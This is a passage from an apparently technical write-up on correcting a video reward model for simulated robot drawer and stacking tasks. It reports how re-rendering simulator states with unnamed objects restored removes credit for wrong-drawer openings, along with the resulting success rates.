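When a reward fails the test and training takes place in simulation, engineers can change the video given to the reward model. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues edit the saved simulator states, returning every object the instruction does not name to its original position and leaving the robot and the named object unchanged. They then render the video again and give it to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, the new video shows that drawer closed and no progress on the task.

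This lowered the average score of the starting policy's wrong-drawer openings from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion did. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

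In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised the rate of wrong stacks to 69%, training on videos re-rendered with objects moved back eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering alone did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task. Nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

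Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt and a list of the objects that the robot should leave alone. It corrects only the credit for moving those objects. If a robot opened the right drawer by wrenching its handle, re-rendering would not change the handle, and the reward model would still have to recognise the damage.
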